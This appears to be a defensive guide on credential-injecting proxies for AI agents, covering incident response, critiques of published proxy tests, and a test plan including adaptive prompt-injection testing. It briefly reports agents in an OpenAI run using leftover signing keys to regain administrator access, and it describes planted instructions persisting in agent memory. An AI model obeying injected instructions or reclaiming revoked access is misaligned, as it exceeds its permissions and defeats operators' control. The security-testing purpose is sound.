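| The proxy refused a placeholder at an unbound host | No, because the real value stayed in the proxy |
| The workload sent or received the real value | Yes, immediately |
| The workload misused a permitted call | Not for this reason alone, but reverse the action and narrow the permissions |
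| An intruder reached the proxy or the secret store | Yes, every secret the intruder could have read |
| Records are missing for the relevant period | Yes, unless other logs rule out a leak |

Rotating a secret is fairly easy with an injecting proxy because the workloads keep their placeholders and only the proxy needs the new value. If a leak is suspected but not confirmed, the operator can install the new secret before revoking the old one, which avoids an interruption. After a confirmed leak, it is safer to revoke the old secret at once and accept some failed requests. Rotation does not remove other keys, accounts or scheduled jobs that the workload created with its access, but the operator can find these in the provider's log.

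The last task is to find what caused the attempt. The investigator can use the request number to find the tool call in the agent's transcript, then read back to the web page, ticket or pasted prompt that preceded it. If the investigator finds no planted text, the agent may have misjudged its task, perhaps after an error. If the transcript contains no matching tool call, installed code probably sent the request. The investigator should then check which other workloads read the same text or installed the same package.

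An attack may continue after the session ends. Thakker warns that planted instructions may survive in the agent's memory, shared configuration or reply templates, and take effect again in the next session. He recommends cleaning every place the agent could write to, as well as revoking credentials. OpenAI had this problem on 19 July, when agents in a separate run found signing-key material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

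If an installation script tries to send a publishing token to an unknown host during a software build, microsandbox advises terminating the sandbox and no longer trusting its output. The operator should discard that build and repeat it in a clean sandbox without the suspect package. Code the agent pushed before the alert also needs review before anyone merges it.

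## Testing that the secret stays hidden and that misuse is logged

The advice to keep using a secret after the proxy refuses its placeholder assumes that the real value never left the proxy. Operators should test that assumption before an incident. Two 2026 papers report such tests, one on a commercial vault and one on CapSeal. In both cases, the system's developers ran the tests.

### Corvic's sixteen probes

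*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes two experiments that researchers at Corvic ran on the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The vault uses connectors, which are records that each hold one service's address and credential. Code in the sandbox names a connector, and the vault injects the credential into requests for that address. The researchers ran their probes from inside the sandbox, with one connector per experiment, and wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

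One experiment used a GitHub connector and the other used a connector for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The design called for both positive and negative controls. The positive control is a request that must succeed because the vault authenticates it. It is needed because a sandbox with no network connection would otherwise pass every test for leaks. The negative controls are requests that must not carry the credential.

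The GitHub request succeeded, although the test code supplied no Authorization header. The sandbox had 20 environment variables, none with a suspicious name or a value that looked like a token, and none of the 12 usual credential files existed. Three public echo services sent back no Authorization header. OpenAI's API replied that the request lacked authentication. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata addresses timed out after six seconds.

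All 16 probes gave the expected result. Five tested whether the vault added the credential only for the right host. Ten covered the process environment, the file system, disclosure to other hosts, the calling code's view of the credential, and cloud metadata, with two probes each. The last tested whether an authorised call worked.

The FRED connector failed because it put the key in the Authorization header, while FRED requires it in the query string. FRED returned a missing-key error, and nothing leaked. The researchers say they scored whether a connector works separately from whether it is secure, which is sensible, but they counted GitHub's working connector among the 16 passes and left out FRED's failure.

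The failed positive control also weakens the other FRED results, because nothing confirms that the vault had a usable credential to leak when the test code contacted the echo services. The researchers also searched for tokens partly by their recognisable prefixes, but FRED's keys are plain strings of 32 letters and digits, so the search could have missed a copy in a variable whose name didn't suggest a credential. The GitHub experiment is better evidence, though it contacted only two echo services and one unrelated API. Third parties ran those echo services, so a fault in the host binding would have sent them a working GitHub token.

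The researchers report that they did not test redirects, OAuth refresh, browser tools, MCP sessions, a compromised destination, or DNS rebinding, in which a host name changes its address between the proxy's check and its connection. They also did not verify the encryption of stored tokens, tenant separation, administrators' access, or the completeness of the audit log. They ran each experiment once, without heavy traffic, and call the result a functional evaluation rather than a certification.

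The paper also scores eight threats before and after adopting the vault. Each score multiplies a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to another host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
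| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the product makers' judgements. They rank the threats, but a fall from 25 to 12 does not mean that the risk halved. None of the 16 probes involved prompt injection, so the prompt injection score is not based on measurement. The biggest drop is justified only if users stop pasting keys into prompts, which a vault can encourage but not enforce. The small drop for connectors with too many permissions is the most convincing of the eight, because a vault does not change what a token is authorized to do.

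### CapSeal's measurements

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secret directly. For both HTTP and SSH, they tested a legitimate request, a prompt that asked the agent to reveal the secret, and an attempt to use the secret on a forbidden host, path or command. They ran the trials from scripts, with fixed prompts and local target servers.

| Result | Both baselines | CapSeal |
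|---|---|---|
| API key leaked (HTTP) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use succeeded (HTTP and SSH) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate request completed (HTTP and SSH) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first row shows a security benefit. The API key leaked in every trial when the agent held it and in none when the broker did. In the SSH leakage and unauthorised use tests, the baselines also scored zero, so CapSeal could not improve on them. Perhaps the prompts were too weak, or the test servers themselves rejected the requests.

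*ACEA* (2026) describes a platform for testing attacks on language models against several defences, including one that does almost nothing. An attack that fails even against that one is too weak to test the others. A useful test of CapSeal's limits on unauthorised use would likewise start with an attack that succeeds when the agent holds the key.

Jin and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 for the rate of unauthorised use. They used Wilson's method, whose upper limit after n trials without a single event is:

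```text
upper limit = z² / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96 and n = 100:   3.84 / 103.84 ≈ 0.037
```

The interval therefore corresponds to about 100 trials and is compatible with unauthorised use succeeding once in 27 attempts. Even that overstates the evidence, because the formula assumes independent trials, and 100 runs of the same script with the same prompt may provide little more evidence than one run.

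The speed measurements are more informative. Over 500 trials per system and protocol, the median HTTP request took 0.160 milliseconds directly and 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal. For SSH commands, the medians were 7.470 and 7.678 milliseconds. CapSeal was faster than two other enforcement designs, but Jin and colleagues had rebuilt both from public descriptions.

The broker nearly doubled the HTTP time, but the extra 0.149 milliseconds is trivial for an agent, because a single model call took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests. The broker timings exclude internet delay because the targets were local, and the SSH times exclude logging in because the connection was already open. A proxy that fetches a secret from a remote store or sets up a second encrypted connection will add more delay.

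Careful logging can add far more delay than the policy checks. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts a credential-injecting proxy in a virtual machine that the processor's hardware isolates from both the agent and the host. Each new HTTPS connection waits until an outside ledger has confirmed its log record. The wait averaged 259 milliseconds, and a task opened 14.6 such connections on average. Typical tasks went from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, a 4% increase that seems acceptable for a record that an intruder can't later erase. The measurements come from a prototype board that emulates the hardware in software. They cover only performance, so they don't show that the design withstands attack.

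None of Jin and colleagues' three research questions concerns CapSeal's audit log, and Corvic did not verify its own log. An operator who wants to know whether a proxy records misuse will have to test it directly.

### How much zero failures can prove

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit usually quoted is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

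```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ 3 / n      (for n above about 30)
```

A hundred clean trials put the failure rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below 0.3%. This estimate, called the rule of three, is standard in medicine. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who assess treatments, recommends it for side effects that nobody has observed. It also recommends asking how thoroughly the original researchers looked for them. In a test of a proxy, a search that can't recognise a token will report no leaks even if there are many.

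A large n doesn't help if the trials miss the likely ways to fail. For the 200,000 forged tokens that Dantuluri and Sundi's broker rejected, the rule gives a limit of 0.0015%. But they generated those tokens at random or by altering valid ones, and any working signature check will reject such tokens almost without exception. The broker also resisted their 11 deliberate attacks on the design, which reveal more because each tests a different check. One removed a restriction from a token, for instance, and another used a token whose parent the operator had revoked.

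An operator should therefore run many different tests rather than repeat one. Repeating a test is useful when its result can vary between runs, as with a log under heavy load or a model that chooses its own actions. A test of a host binding should give the same result every time, so one run is enough until someone changes the proxy, its rules or the sandbox image.

### A test plan for one's own deployment

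The operator first creates a secret used only for testing, so that a leak does no harm. Because the operator knows its exact value, they can search for that value instead of guessing what a token looks like. The operator also sets up two small web servers. One is the test service, the host to which the secret is bound, and it accepts only requests that carry the secret. The other is an echo server outside the binding that logs everything it receives. Both should have public addresses and ordinary certificates, since a well-configured proxy may refuse private addresses and self-signed certificates. Apart from the rules for these two servers, the proxy and sandbox should be configured as in production.

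| Test | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Send a permitted request to the test service | The service receives the secret and accepts the request | Injection doesn't work, so the leak tests below prove little |
| Search the sandbox for the secret | Only the placeholder turns up | A copy remains, and real secrets may have left copies in the same place |
| Send the placeholder to the echo server | The echo server never receives the secret | The host binding is too broad or the proxy doesn't enforce it |
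| Have the test service redirect a request to the echo server | The secret doesn't follow | The proxy or its HTTP library doesn't repeat the host check |
| Send an unknown token to the test service | The proxy replaces or rejects it | An attacker's account could receive data through a permitted host |
| Use a forbidden method on a permitted path | The proxy refuses, and the test service receives nothing | The rule is missing, or the proxy only logs its verdicts |
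| Connect without the proxy, and to the metadata address | Both attempts fail | The network leaves a way round the proxy |
| Refresh an OAuth token | The workload receives placeholders | The workload now holds a working token |
| Cut the proxy off from the secret store | It uses cached secrets until their time limit, then refuses | It forwards requests it should refuse, or one short outage stops every agent |
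| Stop the log from accepting records | The proxy adds no secret to a request it can't record | An attacker could hide a request by filling the disk |
| Compare the refused probes with the log | Each has exactly one correct record | Investigators and alarms can't rely on the log |

The tests should start and end with the permitted request. If it fails at the end, something broke during the tests and may have caused some of the refusals. The request should use the same client and login method as the real agent. An HTTP library might work while Git fails, because Git encodes its credentials differently.

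Before the real search, the operator should plant the test secret in a file and an environment variable of a spare sandbox to confirm that the search can find it. The real search should cover the places where old copies usually survive, such as the home directory, shell history and snapshots, along with the proxy's own log and crash dumps. It should also cover the agent's transcript, since Chen and colleagues traced most of the leaks in their study to printed debugging output. The operator should decode Base64 strings before searching them, because text in front of the secret, such as a username, can change the secret's encoded form.

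For its test, the echo server has to be on the egress allowlist but have no secret assigned to it. If the server isn't on the allowlist, the proxy may refuse the request for that reason alone, and the test won't check the host binding. Depending on its settings, the proxy may refuse the placeholder or let it through as worthless text. In either case, the echo server's log must not contain the secret. The operator can then take the server off the allowlist and check that the proxy refuses the request.

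The test service can also return the headers it receives, which shows what the proxy does when a reply contains a secret. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that services may leak credentials this way, and their design does not rule it out. If the test secret reaches the workload, the operator should assume that a production service that returns the headers it receives would expose a real secret.

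The tester should pair each forbidden method with a permitted one. For billing-fixer, the tester might read a pull request with GET and then try to change it with PATCH. If both fail, the tester can't tell whether the rule blocked the PATCH. The tester should also check the test service's log, in case the proxy is logging verdicts without enforcing them.

An outage of the secret store should be tested with a full cache and with an empty one. With a full cache, permitted requests should continue to succeed until the cached secret reaches its time limit. The operator then restarts the proxy to empty the cache and repeats the request. The proxy should refuse it with a message that describes a fault, not a denial. A request carrying an unknown token should also fail at this point. When the store comes back, permitted requests should succeed again without another restart.

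### Checking that each refusal left one record

Each refused probe should carry its own number in a header, which the proxy records in the field it keeps for identifiers supplied by the workload. The tester runs these probes in a separate sandbox and writes the expected record for each one beforehand. After the run, a short program compares the two sets:

```python
from collections import Counter

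fields = ["workload", "secret", "host", "method", "path",
          "verdict", "reason", "enforced"]
count = Counter(r["probe"] for r in records)

missing  = [p for p in expected if count[p] == 0]
repeated = [p for p in expected if count[p] > 1]
unknown  = [p for p in count if p not in expected]
wrong    = [r for r in records if r["probe"] in expected
            and any(r[f] != expected[r["probe"]][f] for f in fields)]
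```

`records` holds the log entries from the test sandbox, and `expected` maps each probe's number to the record it should have produced. All four lists should be empty.

A missing record means a real attempt could also go unrecorded. The proxy may have refused the request before its logging code ran, as Infisical's does with malformed authentication. Repeated records inflate the counts that alarms depend on. Many HTTP clients retry automatically, so the tester should turn retries off before concluding that the proxy is at fault. A record that matches no test request suggests that another program in the sandbox is sending requests, or that the proxy has attributed another workload's request to this one.

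Wrong records can do the most damage in an investigation because they look reliable. For instance, if the proxy logs an attempt to misuse the secret as an outage of the secret store, nobody will look for an attacker.

The program should read the records from the remote store that investigators use, since a record may be saved on the proxy's disk but never reach that store. It should also be run under load, which could mean sending 1,000 forbidden requests over many connections at once. If every record arrives, the rule of three suggests that the proxy loses fewer than 0.3% under those conditions, though requests in the same burst are not fully independent. Cutting the proxy's power during a second burst shows how many recent records a crash would destroy. Even in Airlock, an intruder who takes over the proxy can destroy the last few seconds of records for file accesses, DNS queries and unencrypted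 requests, because only new HTTPS connections wait for the ledger.

Sending the placeholder to the echo server should also have triggered a page. If nobody received one, the fault lies in the alarm rules or the paging system, and the team should find it before someone attempts real misuse.

### Testing with a hijacked agent

None of these tests needs a language model. Leaving the model out makes tests of whether the secret stays hidden stricter, because a tester with a shell in the sandbox can do anything a hijacked agent could, and doesn't first have to persuade a model to cooperate. Dantuluri and Sundi hold their broker to the same standard by assuming that an attacker controls everything the model writes.

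Skilled people should do some of this testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares automated and human attacks on defences against prompt injection. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human testers together succeeded in all of them. The paper recommends giving testers the details of every defence. For a proxy, that means its rules, list of hosts and documentation.

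Measuring how often an agent will misuse an action that policy permits does require running a model. A fixed list of hostile prompts will probably understate the problem, because real attackers revise their prompts when one fails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested several current models against an attacker that learned from each attempt. The most resistant, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the largest budget. Results also depend on which attack is used. On the same 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, an earlier adaptive attack succeeded in 2 and the paper's own attack succeeded in 6.

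Kodathala's gateway test used AgentDojo with a fixed attack. Over 20 pairs of task and attack, both models resisted even without the gateway, so the attack success rate was already zero and the gateway could not reduce it. The gateway blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A test with a model should therefore include ordinary tasks, because otherwise a proxy that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

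Testers should also record what stopped each attack. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two defences that both prevented every attack from succeeding. In one, adaptive attacks got the model to propose the malicious tool call in 53.3% of cases, and a check outside the model blocked every call. The other depended on the model continuing to refuse, which a stronger attack might change. A refusal in a proxy's decision log shows that the proxy stopped the attack, while a missing entry means that either the model declined or the attack never got as far as a request.

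Attack software can also fail because of its own limitations. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, tested its defence with an adaptive attack tool. For most configurations the tool never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. An operator can check for this problem by first running the attack on an agent that holds the test secret directly. If the attack can't extract the secret from that agent, its failure against the proxy doesn't show that the proxy works.

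Searches of research preprints found no independent test of a credential-injecting proxy under adaptive prompt injection, though one may exist elsewhere. The nearest results concern other controls outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) put secrets in models' prompts and attacked nine defence configurations with a program that kept revising its approach. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A filter that used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for proxies, which also enforce rules in code, but a reply filter is much simpler than a proxy that handles many services and protocols.

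*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a procedure for testing systems that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the policy, adapts to it, and tries to forge the labels that mark where data came from and to persuade users to approve harmful actions. The tester measures how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval and how much delay the checks add. Whether such systems would withstand a strong attacker was still an open question in June 2026, according to the paper. The procedure would need few changes to test a proxy, and the test secret and echo server would show clearly whether an attack had succeeded.
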